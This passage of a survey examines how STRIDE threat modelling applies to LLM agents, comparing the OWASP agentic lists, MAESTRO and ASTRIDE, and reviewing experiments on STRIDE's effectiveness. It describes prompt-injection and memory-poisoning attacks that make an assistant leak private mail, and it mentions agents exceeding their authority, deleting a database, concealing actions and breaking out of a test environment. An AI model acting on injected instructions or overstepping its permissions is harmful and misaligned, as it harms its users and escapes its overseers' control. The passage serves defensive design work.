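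*Who is the 'I' in AI?* focuses on an owner who refuses to accept responsibility for what an autonomous agent did. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz focus on tracing a harmful output back to the data behind it. OWASP's T8 covers actions that nobody can trace because logs are poor or the agent's decisions are opaque. OWASP adds that agents make tracing harder by following several lines of reasoning at once. Moia and colleagues also describe the reverse problem for a chatbot on a user's own device, where an attacker impersonates the user, who then cannot prove that someone else sent the malicious requests.

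Suppose Ana's assistant sends a rude reply to the organiser. The log shows that the assistant sent it from her account at 10:14, but not whether the reply came from Ana's request, a model error or an injection in the invitation. To investigate, she would also need a record of the prompt text. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* recommends audit trails for prompts, tools and outputs. OWASP wants the logs signed and unchangeable, which would prevent a hijacked agent from erasing evidence of what it did. Even a perfect log would show only what the model had read, and people would still have to infer which part caused the action.

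Complete logs also create a risk to confidentiality, because a log of every prompt contains copies of Ana's private mail. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* lists log messages among the routes by which an agent's software can disclose information. The paper leaves repudiation out of its audit because it treats log integrity as separate from the coding flaws it looks for. Moia and colleagues say that missing logs are not a threat in themselves but make other attacks harder to detect. That may explain why they apply repudiation to only one of their 11 agent threats.

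### Information disclosure

Information disclosure violates confidentiality. Most mappings concentrate on what a model memorised during training, which was the main concern before models had tools. Mauri and Damiani give a precise definition. Let *f* be a training set, *e* any entry in it and *r* a random entry. Train one model, *F*, on *f*, and another, *F*′, on

*f*′ = (*f* − {*e*}) + {*r*}.

The training set is confidential if an observer of *F* can infer the same information about *e* as an observer of *F*′. That is, replacing one person's record with a random one should not change what an outsider can learn about that person.

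An agent could satisfy this definition and still leak its user's private data, because data such as Ana's tax return is in her mailbox, not in the training data. Mauri and Damiani's second definition, for the model in use, allows it to expose only its input and output. An assistant that attaches the tax return to a message could still meet this definition, because the leak is in the output.

The mappings that deal with agents address this problem more directly. In Moia and colleagues' scenario, an agent collects private details such as the user's location and sends them to a central model for processing. An attacker might intercept the data in transit, break into the cloud service or be one of its employees. Moia and colleagues list encryption in transit, access control and logging among their controls. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* identifies web addresses, log messages and error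 messages as three things that can carry data out of an agent's software. It names the network client and the logger as the components that handle them, so a developer knows where to put checks.

Encryption stops an eavesdropper on the network from reading a web request, but it doesn't help if an injection gets Ana's assistant to send her home address to the attacker in that request. A check in the network client could block it.

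OWASP's taxonomy has no separate entry for disclosure. Leaks appear as consequences of other threats. For example, if someone tricks a customer service agent into extracting valuable records and emailing them out, OWASP classes this as tool misuse. This is partly because OWASP already lists sensitive information disclosure among the risks of language model applications in general, and wanted this taxonomy to cover what is new about agents. OWASP judged that the ways agents leak data are new, but that the leaks themselves are not. Someone who used the 17 threats as a complete checklist could still examine every way of hijacking the assistant without listing the private data it can reach.

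### Denial of service

Denial of service violates availability. Language models are easy to overload because producing an answer takes far more computation than asking a question. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz mention "sponge examples", inputs designed to make a model use as much energy and time as possible. For the chatbot on a user's device, Moia and colleagues describe an attacker stealing a user's access key to run up charges or exhaust the user's allowance.

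Agents make this worse because they can create work for themselves. Under T4, resource overload, OWASP notes that agents schedule tasks, start processes and call other agents without anyone watching. In one scenario, an attacker uses up the agent's quota with an outside service, so legitimate requests fail. OWASP also describes an attack that traps an agent in endless reflection on its own plans, but classifies it as goal manipulation (T6) because the attack works by changing the agent's goals.

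A runaway loop can occur without an attacker, even when every assistant works as designed. Suppose Ana's assistant thanks the organiser, whose own assistant replies to every message. Ana's assistant answers each reply, and the exchange continues until her monthly allowance is gone. OWASP's controls include quotas, monitoring and a limit on how often an agent can request tasks in one session, and any of these could end the exchange. OWASP also suggests adding capacity automatically as demand grows. That would keep the assistant available, but without a quota it would also make the loop more expensive.

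Attackers can also target security controls. In *The Aegis Protocol*, agents use zero-knowledge proofs to show that they comply with a policy without revealing the data behind the claim. These proofs take a lot of computation, so an attacker could overload an agent by requesting many of them. The protocol filters out invalid requests, but the paper lists frequent valid ones as a remaining risk.

Mauri and Damiani define availability more broadly than most. They consider a model available only if its outputs are useful and clearly different from random noise, so a model that promptly returns nonsense is unavailable. They also describe an attacker who slows a model down until its predictions are out of date, and analyse this under tampering because the attacker interferes with how the model runs.

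### Elevation of privilege and the confused deputy

Elevation of privilege violates authorisation. Nagaraja and Bahsi use the term in close to its traditional sense. In their example, weak access controls let an attacker change the model's parameters or read patients' data. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* looks for file paths and sandbox settings that could let an agent access parts of the computer it should not.

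Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz's alignment bypass is a bigger departure because it treats a model's safety training as a privilege boundary, so anyone who talks the model out of a refusal has elevated their privileges. But a chatbot that writes forbidden text has not gained access to anything. For an agent, the comparison could also mislead designers into relying on refusals as if they were permissions.

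*Who is the 'I' in AI?* describes a threat in which the agent itself exceeds its authority, which can happen without an attacker. The agent uses a permission nobody granted, spends more than its budget or carries on after its time has run out. Ana's assistant would do this if she asked it to accept one invitation and it accepted three, even if it was trying to help.

The most important case for agents is the *confused deputy*, the tricked program to which David C compared language models. The deputy has a power that the attacker lacks, and the attacker gets the deputy to use it rather than stealing it. In OWASP's example, an agent is allowed to query a database. An attacker without access asks the agent for confidential records, and the agent runs the query without checking whether the attacker may see the results. The attack changes nobody's permissions. It works because the agent is authorized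 to make the query and the database can't check whom the agent is acting for.

*SoK* counts this use of an agent's privileges as privilege escalation and treats it as a means to other goals, such as stealing data. OWASP recommends giving the agent only the permissions it needs when it acts for a user, and checking that the user who submitted the prompt is authorised to take the requested action.

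The second control works well for a company agent that serves many employees, because the system can compare each request with the rights of the employee who made it. It does little for Ana, because her assistant acts with her own privileges, while the deputy OWASP describes has more privileges than its user. If an injected email tells the assistant to send out her tax return, the system will check Ana's rights, and she may send her tax return to anyone. The order really comes from the email's author, who never logged in. Ana's protection has to come from the first control, perhaps by allowing the assistant to write only to the organiser during this task.

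Moia and colleagues describe a threat nearly identical to Ana's, in which an attacker sends an email with a hidden instruction and the agent carries it out. They rate its severity at 7.1 and classify it under STRIDE as tampering, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The controls they list are isolating the agent's runtime environment, giving software the minimum permissions, and detecting, formatting, cleaning and validating the input.

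### OWASP's lists and the six categories

In December 2025 OWASP published a second list, for readers who want priorities more than a full taxonomy. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) introduced the ten risks, numbered ASI01 to ASI10, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, and said OWASP had updated the taxonomy of 17 threats to match. OWASP credits more than 100 experts with helping to develop the list.

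OWASP's taxonomy does not assign STRIDE categories to agent threats, but others have tried to connect the two. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, links OWASP's agent threats to a version of STRIDE with two extra categories, "lack of accountability" and "misunderstanding". *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a single category to STRIDE for attacks specific to agents. Neither is an official mapping.

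Some of the 17 threats fit clearly into STRIDE's original six categories. Identity spoofing (T9), repudiation (T8), resource overload (T4) and privilege compromise (T3) have nearly the same names as categories. Poisoning an agent's memory (T1) or the messages between agents (T12) is a form of tampering. The Top 10 entries are harder to place. The descriptions in the next table follow Sotiropoulos and colleagues and *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026). The last column compares them with STRIDE's definitions and is not OWASP's own classification.

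| Entry | What goes wrong | Closest STRIDE categories |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Hidden or indirect instructions redirect the agent | Tampering, elevation of privilege |
| ASI02 Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool to do harm | No clear match |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | Someone abuses the agent's credentials or inherited permissions | Spoofing, elevation of privilege |
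| ASI04 Supply chain vulnerabilities | A tool or plugin that the agent loads is compromised | Tampering |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | The agent runs code that it should not | Elevation of privilege |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | False content in memory changes later behaviour | Tampering |
| ASI07 Insecure communication between agents | Forged messages misdirect other agents | Spoofing, tampering |
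| ASI08 Cascading failures | One false signal spreads through automated systems | Denial of service, in part |
| ASI09 Exploitation of human trust | A convincing explanation gets a person to approve harm | No clear match |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | The agent itself is misaligned or conceals what it does | Elevation of privilege, in part |

Repudiation and information disclosure do not appear in the last column. In the Top 10, as in the taxonomy, a leak can result from an entry but is not itself an entry. For example, Sotiropoulos and colleagues illustrate goal hijacking with an attack that stole data. Both lists are therefore useful to an agent designer, since working through STRIDE brings up secrecy and logging explicitly, while working through the Top 10 brings up misplaced human trust.

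The entries also overlap, and OWASP's two publications from the same month classify the same incidents differently. When Replit's agent deleted SaaStr's database, Sotiropoulos and colleagues classified it as an example of a rogue agent, while the taxonomy lists it under supply chain attacks, even though nobody had compromised a component. They classify an incident with Amazon's Q coding agent as tool misuse, and the taxonomy again lists it as a supply chain attack.

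Kumar and colleagues deal with the overlap by letting an incident have several codes. They set rules for what evidence each entry requires and applied them to the 451 records in their registry that fall within the list's scope. Exploitation of human trust, for example, requires that a person relied on the agent's output and took the harmful action themselves. All 451 records received at least one code, which shows that the ten entries cover the known incidents but not that they sort them into distinct categories.

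### Actions and data in the mappings

The final table brings together the main threats and controls. OWASP's rows appear under the STRIDE category that fits the threat best.

| Category | Property | Agent threat | Control | Concerns | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A thief uses the agent's stolen identity | Identity checks, least privilege, monitoring | Actions and data | OWASP |
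| Spoofing | Authentication | A false server poses as the model's | Encryption in transit, device authentication | Actions and data | Moia and colleagues |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone plants false entries in memory | Validation, separate sessions, snapshots | Data, then actions | OWASP |
| Tampering | Integrity | A prompt injection changes what the model does | Input filters, fine-tuning | Actions | Nagaraja and Bahsi |
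| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Nobody can trace an action to its cause | Complete, signed logs | Actions | OWASP |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Someone intercepts private data on its way to the model | Encryption in transit, access control | Data | Moia and colleagues |
| Denial of service | Availability | The agent's tasks exhaust its resources | Quotas, limits on requests | Neither | OWASP |
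| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A hidden instruction in an email triggers a harmful action | Isolation, minimum permissions, input checks | Actions | Moia and colleagues |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | The agent gains powers that nobody granted it | Cryptographic proof that it follows policy | Actions | *The Aegis Protocol* |

STRIDE gives confidentiality its own category but spreads action integrity over spoofing, tampering and elevation of privilege. This is because STRIDE sorts threats by the property they violate, and an agent's action depends on three of those properties. The order has to come from someone entitled to give it (authentication), the information behind the action has to be sound (integrity), and the action has to fall within the authority the user delegated (authorisation).

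Suppose Ana's assistant sends her registration details to a stranger. If the stranger had logged in as Ana, this would be spoofing. If someone had changed the organiser's address in the assistant's memory, it would be tampering. If the assistant had bypassed a rule that it could write only to people in her address book, it would be elevation of privilege. The same details leak in each case, but a different control would be needed to prevent it.

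A fourth version fits none of the three categories in the strict sense. The stranger sends an email under his own name, it arrives unaltered, and the assistant does what it says using a permission it has. OWASP's definition of tool misuse (T2) describes this situation, since the agent stays within its authorised permissions. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a booking agent is allowed to reserve seats, and an attacker gets it to reserve 500 instead of one. The mappings disagree about where to put prompt injection largely because each has to widen a different category to include it.

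Accidents are another gap. Moia and colleagues define all six categories by what an adversary does, which excludes a message sent to the wrong Mike by mistake and many of the accidents in incident registries. Kohnfelder and Garg's original definition of a threat included unintended events. OWASP covers some accidents under misaligned behaviour (T7), which can arise without malicious input.

Microsoft's advice to start from assets, including the integrity of agent actions, avoids part of the difficulty. The designers of Ana's assistant could start there, then use STRIDE to ask, for each consequential action, who could forge the order, what could corrupt the information the action relies on, and whose authority the assistant would be using.

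## Tests and criticisms of STRIDE for agents

The published mappings show that experts can sort threats to agents into STRIDE's categories, but not that a team using STRIDE would find those threats. Researchers have tested how well people find threats with STRIDE, but those tests used ordinary software.

### Experiments on ordinary software

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015) set out to measure how well STRIDE works. They knew of no earlier attempt, although Microsoft had used STRIDE for years. They had 57 master's students in computer science analyse a digital publishing system that journalists use to produce an online newspaper for subscribers and advertisers. The main results come from the first 41 students, who worked in ten teams. Each team drew a data flow diagram of part or all of the system and applied STRIDE per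 element, using a catalogue of example threats.

Two security experts then marked the reports. If *TP* is the number of correct threats in a report, *FP* the number of wrong ones and *FN* the number that the team missed, then

precision = *TP* / (*TP* + *FP*) and recall = *TP* / (*TP* + *FN*).

The teams were usually right about the threats they reported, but they missed most threats. Results varied widely, from one team that found 53 threats and missed two to another that found eight and missed 52. Teams that spent longer did not find more threats. The students thought the method was fairly easy, and most did not realise how many threats they had missed.

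In the third year, 16 students in four teams analysed a version of the system that already had authentication and access controls. They took about three times as long, and recall fell from 0.36 to 0.31.

In 2018 Katja Tuma and Riccardo Scandariato compared STRIDE per element with STRIDE per interaction, where the analyst looks at pairs of connected elements, such as a sensor sending readings to a gateway. Tuma (2021), *Efficiency and Automation in Threat Analysis of Software Systems*, reprints their account of the experiment. In 27 teams, 110 master's students analysed a system for monitoring a home remotely. Most rated their own security expertise as limited or worse. The table gives averages per team for both studies.

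| | Publishing system, per element | Home monitoring, per element | Home monitoring, per interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Correct threats | 21.1 | 14.3 | 11.6 |
| Missed threats | 38.7 | 8.8 | 11.8 |
| Wrong threats | 4.9 | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| Hours | 25.1 | 3.5 | 3.95 |
| Precision | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Recall | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Precision and recall are averages of the individual teams' scores, so they don't exactly match what the counts above would give. The hours are not comparable between the studies because the 2015 figure includes writing up the threats, which took about half the time. Recall was the only statistically significant difference between the two variants.

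In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) repeated the comparison with 45 students and the same home monitoring system. The per-interaction teams did slightly better this time, but there was again no significant difference in precision or in correct threats per hour, so the choice between the two variants probably doesn't matter much.

### What carries over to agents

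The exact figures don't apply to threat modelling for agents, because the participants were students and neither system contained a component that might follow instructions in the data it reads.

How the researchers counted missed threats is a more serious limitation. Scandariato and colleagues counted a threat as missed if it appeared in STRIDE's own catalogue, applied to the system, and was absent from the team's report. In the 2018 experiment, a threat counted as correct only if the team had put it in the right STRIDE category. Both studies therefore measured how thoroughly people apply STRIDE and could not show whether its categories leave out threats, as critics say they do for agents.

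Some of the human weaknesses probably carry over. In both the 2018 experiment and its replication, teams found fewer repudiation and elevation of privilege threats than other kinds, perhaps partly because STRIDE's chart applies those two categories to fewer elements. But for an agent, elevation of privilege includes the confused deputy, the threat its designers most need to find.

Tuma also reports that teams did best on data flows that cross a trust boundary and were more often wrong about processes and data stores. A team with the same weakness could easily overlook the text from strangers that Ana's assistant keeps inside the boundary, in its mailbox and memory.

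No published experiment seems to have asked teams of people to analyse an agent with STRIDE and counted the threats they missed. The closest test is in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets agents make payments. The researchers had a catalogue of 48 threats to the protocol, derived from MAESTRO, a newer method designed for agents. They ran STRIDE-GPT, a tool that uses a language model to produce a STRIDE analysis, five times without showing it the catalogue or any of MAESTRO's terms. A language model then judged that the tool's results covered 32 of the 48 threats (67%) at least partly.

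That is a respectable score for a method from 1999, but it means a third of the catalogue was missed. The score also measures only how well one automated tool reproduces the results of a different method, according to an automated judge. A person using STRIDE might do better or worse, and nobody knows whether the 48 threats are the right ones.

### Where prompt injection belongs

Prompt injection is the hardest threat to assign to a STRIDE category. Nagaraja and Bahsi call it tampering, while others also classify it as elevation of privilege. One could also argue that it is spoofing.

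Prompt injection could be classed as tampering because the attacker changes what goes into the prompt. Kohnfelder and Garg's tampering category includes causing a trusted entity to modify data improperly. This covers an injection that gets Ana's assistant to delete an appointment, but not one that gets it to forward her tax return, since forwarding changes no data.

The attack is arguably spoofing because the model treats a stranger's text as if it came from Ana. Kohnfelder and Garg describe spoofing threats as involving the "ability to change the identity associated with an object", and they give forged email as an example. Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge text by its style more than by its label supports this reading. But the organiser who sends a doctored invitation may use his real name, in which case the model is wrong about the role of his words, not about who he is.

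Elevation of privilege has the most support in the 1999 memo, which lists "running untrusted data as native code in a trusted process", for example through a buffer overrun, where oversized input spills into memory and the computer runs it. Similarly, Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, describe prompt injection as code execution in which the code is natural language and the model is the interpreter. The comparison isn't exact, because the processor never runs the words of the email, and the program around the model only carries out requests that it would have accepted anyway.

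A less famous example in the memo fits better. A Windows server that handles a client's request is supposed to "impersonate" the client, which means using the client's permissions instead of its own. If the programmer forgets this step, the server performs privileged operations for someone who has no right to them. Kohnfelder and Garg list this under both elevation of privilege and information disclosure, the latter because the client can then read whatever the server can. The server is a confused deputy, much like Ana's assistant when it obeys an injected email.

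The choice of category matters if a team picks its controls by category. For Ana's assistant, it could lead to quite different designs:

| Category | What the team thinks went wrong | Controls it would probably choose | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering | Malicious text reached the prompt | Filter emails and web pages, train the model to ignore instructions in them | A reworded instruction gets past both |
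| Spoofing | The model took the text for Ana's | Mark the source of each passage, authenticate senders | The model ignores the markers |
| Elevation of privilege | The sender got the use of Ana's permissions | Reduce the permissions, check each action outside the model | The assistant misuses a permission that it still has |

The published mappings are consistent with this. Nagaraja and Bahsi use only the tampering category, and they mention input filters and fine-tuning. Moia and colleagues also include elevation of privilege, and they add isolation and minimum permissions. But the difference could equally be because Nagaraja and Bahsi studied a chatbot, while Moia and colleagues studied an agent.

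*LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) raises the same concern about automated analysis. The researchers asked five language models to sort threats to 5G mobile networks into STRIDE categories, and the best reached 72% accuracy. They warn that wrong answers could lead engineers to omit necessary countermeasures or add useless ones, but they didn't measure how often this happens. Newer models may classify threats better.

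A team can avoid most of the problem by listing prompt injection under every category that fits and considering the controls for each. This produces some duplicate entries, but they do less harm than a missing permission check. If the team must choose one category, elevation of privilege is the safest choice because its usual controls still work after an injection succeeds.

### Criticisms and replies

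*Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026), an article from the security firm Bishop Fox, argues that an agent has no fixed role in a data flow diagram. It is a process, but it can also behave like a data store, a data flow or an outside actor, and one part of a system may trust it while another should not.

Drawing the agent's components separately, as in the diagram of Ana's assistant, partly solves this problem. The model is then a process with its own trust boundary, and all six categories apply to it. STRIDE can handle an agent drawn this way, though the diagram takes more work.

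Bishop Fox accepts that STRIDE is sometimes enough. It gives the example of an AI travel agent that only passes requests between employees and an internal database, and argues that replacing the agent with an ordinary program would not materially change the threats. That holds only if nobody untrustworthy can write to the database. In an example later in the article, malicious text in a vendor's file changes which airline the agent prefers, whereas an ordinary program would have ignored it.

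Another complaint is that agents behave unpredictably. Leath and Huang argue that traditional threat modelling relies on fairly static trust boundaries, whereas an agent's boundaries depend on what the model does. After a single message, the agent might read a file, run a command, query a database and send the results elsewhere.

However, the boundaries between levels of privilege stay the same from one task to the next, even though the agent's requests cross different ones. Designers can therefore draw every flow that the agent's permissions allow, whether or not they expect the agent to use it. This is easy for Ana's assistant, which has only a few tools, but much harder for a coding agent that can run any command or install new tools. The best its designers can do may be to draw a boundary around the sandbox and assume that anything can happen inside it.

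A diagram also goes out of date when a developer gives the agent a new tool. Leath and Huang recommend rerunning the analysis automatically whenever the code changes and showing developers only the new threats. Teams could do this with STRIDE as well.

Critics also point out that agents can cause harm without an attacker. Bishop Fox gives the example of a booking agent that buys tickets for the wrong employee, or buys them for next year because they are cheaper.

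Kohnfelder and Garg's definition of a threat covers accidents as well as attacks, and so do many of their examples. Their tampering examples include data corrupted by faulty code, and their repudiation examples include a user who deletes sensitive files "inadvertently or maliciously". They also list coding errors under information disclosure and denial of service. Later descriptions narrowed the method. Scandariato and colleagues' 2015 definitions mostly describe what a "threat agent" does, so a team following them would have little reason to consider an accident such as a ticket for the wrong year.

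Returning to the original definition solves only part of the problem. An agent that deletes a file by mistake has arguably tampered with data. But if an agent buys the wrong ticket, it has used a permission it was given and done its assigned task badly, which none of the six categories clearly covers.

The memo also has a section called "Beyond the basic threats", for problems that software alone can't fully prevent. Three of them resemble problems with agents:

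- *Privilege misuse* is when someone with administrator rights does something unsafe, such as browsing an untrusted website or editing a document from an untrusted source.
- A *rogue administrator* turns those rights against the system. Kohnfelder and Garg add that the harm is more often unintentional.
- *Trust abuse* is when software from a trusted source violates the user's privacy, deliberately or not, for instance by sending a user's profile to the vendor without asking.

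Privilege misuse closely describes the risk with Ana's assistant, which reads strangers' web pages and can also send mail for her. The memo points to Windows features that let people do everyday work with reduced rights, and an agent could similarly give up its permissions before it opens an untrusted page. The rogue administrator is the nearest match for the OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environment in July 2026. The memo has little advice for this case, because an administrator has "godlike powers" that the software can hardly restrain. An agent doesn't need such powers, so its designers have more options for restricting it.

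Kohnfelder and Garg wanted product teams to consider these problems too, and to explain which ones a product did not address. Using only the six categories therefore leaves out part of the original method.

The most serious criticism is that STRIDE can miss harm caused by a chain of permitted steps. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025), which analyses an agent for monitoring networks, argues that STRIDE can't follow a threat through an agent's memory, planning and use of tools. Leath and Huang similarly say that a function call may look harmless by itself but become part of an attack when a model combines it with others. For example, Ana's assistant normally reads her tax return and sends emails, but it could leak the return by combining the two.

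The memo mentions that attacks can have several steps, but it describes one minor break-in leading to another. In Ana's case there may be no break-in. STRIDE per element makes this gap worse because the analyst considers the mailbox and the outgoing mail at different times. STRIDE per interaction covers only pairs of elements, and in the 2018 experiment it did not help teams find more threats.

Analysing whole scenarios looks more promising. In *Finding security threats that matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues compared STRIDE with eSTRIDE, a variant in which analysts first choose the most important assets and then follow them through the system from end to end. They observed 15 industry participants at two automotive organisations, each of which had one team using STRIDE and one using eSTRIDE. Both methods produced the same number of threats in the time available, but the eSTRIDE teams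 found twice as many high-priority ones.

This is weak evidence, because there were only four teams and none of them analysed an agent. But it suggests that the weakness lies in going through a diagram one element at a time, and that the six categories can be kept. Ana's designers could follow her tax return from the mailbox to every route by which it might leave. They would lose some coverage. *Towards Efficiency and Quality Assurance in Threat Analysis of Software Systems* (Tuma, 2018) acknowledges that the shortcuts that save time also skip less important parts of the system.

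### ASTRIDE's extra category

*ASTRIDE* keeps STRIDE's six categories and adds A, for attacks specific to AI agents. The new category includes prompt injection, context poisoning (planting false material in an agent's memory or prompt), unsafe use of tools and subversion of the model's reasoning. This gives a team an obvious place to record threats that the other mappings assign to different categories.

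The letter A classifies threats by the kind of system they affect, whereas the other letters classify them by the property they violate, so it overlaps with them. A poisoned memory, for example, is both an agent-specific attack and a case of tampering. Labelling a threat an "agent-specific attack" also doesn't suggest which control to use, because a filter, a permission check or a spending limit could each be the answer.

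*ASTRIDE* is also the name of a tool that applies the seven categories automatically. Several models that can read images list the threats in a diagram, and OpenAI's gpt-oss combines their lists. The designers used about 1,200 computer-generated diagrams with threats marked on them, two-thirds to train the image models and the rest for validation and testing.

To evaluate the models, they plotted the errors during training and showed a few analyses from before and after it. The gap between training and validation errors suggested overfitting, meaning that a model had partly memorised its examples. One model at first found only a prompt injection, but after training it also found context poisoning and unsafe tool use.

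ASTRIDE's designers conclude that it significantly improves the accuracy of threat identification, but they report no precision, recall or comparison with human analysts. They also did not test the tool with and without the new category, A, so the results don't show whether A helps. *Beyond the Mandate* sought to include ASTRIDE in its comparison but found no public material for reproducing the tool's analysis.

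### MAESTRO's seven layers

In MAESTRO, which the AI researcher Ken Huang introduced in 2025, the analyst looks for threats in each of an agent system's seven layers. An article by Bishop Fox illustrates them with an agent that books flights for a company. The last column below is not from the article and applies STRIDE's definitions to its examples.

| Layer | Example | Closest STRIDE category |
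|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | Too many requests exhaust the model's computing resources | Denial of service |
| 2. Data operations | Malicious text in a vendor's file makes the agent favour that vendor | Tampering |
| 3. Agent frameworks | A compromised software library lets an attacker run code on the server | Elevation of privilege |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | An attacker steals the keys for booking flights from a cloud computer | Information disclosure, then spoofing |
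| 5. Evaluation and observability | The agent sends private employee data to a vendor | Information disclosure |
| 6. Security and compliance | An agent with too many permissions changes travel approvals | Elevation of privilege |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | A vendor's response tells the agent to skip the approval step | Disputed, as a prompt injection |

The sixth layer runs alongside all the others. Most of the examples fit a STRIDE category easily, because the layers group threats by where they arise rather than by what they do, as STRIDE does. Bishop Fox recommends using both. *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* (2025), which applies MAESTRO to a protocol for communication between agents, also describes the framework as an extension of STRIDE and other existing methods. The layers are useful reminders of parts a designer might leave out of a diagram, such as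 the logging system or the supplier of a software library.

The layers don't settle the argument about prompt injection, because choosing a layer can apparently be as difficult as choosing a STRIDE category. Leath and Huang put prompt injection in layer 1, where the model receives the text, while Bishop Fox puts it in layer 7, where the text comes from. Bishop Fox also puts excessive permissions in layer 6 at one point and layer 4 at another.

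The evidence for MAESTRO is mainly examples of its use. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025) chose it on the grounds that methods based on STRIDE have concentrated on attacks such as data poisoning and backdoors. This is true of some early adaptations of STRIDE for machine learning, but the original categories include neither attack by name and apply to any software. Like that paper, the network-monitoring study applied MAESTRO without having another team analyse the same agent with STRIDE.

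Leath and Huang built MAESTRO into a scanner for agents' source code. In a scan of an assistant with five tools, it identified 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats. It linked several of the threats into one path, in which a user's message influenced the model, the model's output reached the tools unchecked, and one of the tools could run commands on the server. Huang was evaluating his own method, and he and Leath credit it with making that path visible. But the scanner already had the data flows, and they don't report what it found in the same code with MAESTRO switched off.

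### Lists that prompt and lists that claim to be complete

Much of the disagreement about STRIDE depends on what people expect from a list of threats. They can use it as a set of prompts to look in places they would otherwise ignore, or they can treat it as complete and consider a system safe once no threats on the list remain.

The ticket for the wrong year would refute STRIDE if the list were meant to be complete, because STRIDE doesn't cover that threat. But its inventors did not claim completeness, since they described further threats beyond the six. When a reviewer asked for evidence that Microsoft's approaches were the right ones, Shostack, who was responsible for Microsoft's method in 2008, replied that he claimed only that they were useful. Tuma reviewed 26 techniques for finding threats and reports that many of them also offer no guarantee that the results are correct or complete.

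STRIDE per element can still make an analysis feel complete, because the chart has a fixed number of boxes to fill. In the 2018 experiment, about 30% of the threats that teams reported were duplicates. Tuma attributes many of these to "fabrication", where students mistakenly invented threats to cover every box. A team analysing an agent could fill all the boxes this way without considering what happens when the agent reads a stranger's email.

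A list of prompts needs a different test, which is whether people find more with it than without it. The closest to such a test is the third year of the publishing study, when the four teams wrote requirements for authentication and access control before and after using STRIDE. At first they only assumed that users would log in somehow. After the analysis, they asked for passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire, and proof to customers that the newspaper's site was genuine. Scandariato and colleagues treat this as a preliminary observation because there were few teams and no comparison group. The students could also have improved just by thinking about the system for longer.

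By this standard, overlapping categories do little harm, and a letter for agents might be worth adding even if it is untidy. ASTRIDE's A would be useful if it got designers to ask who wrote each piece of text that the model reads. An experiment could check this by giving some teams the six categories, others the six plus A, and others no list, then counting the real threats each group found in the same agent. For a fair comparison, the organisers would have to identify the real threats without using any of the methods being tested, perhaps from successful attacks and recorded accidents.
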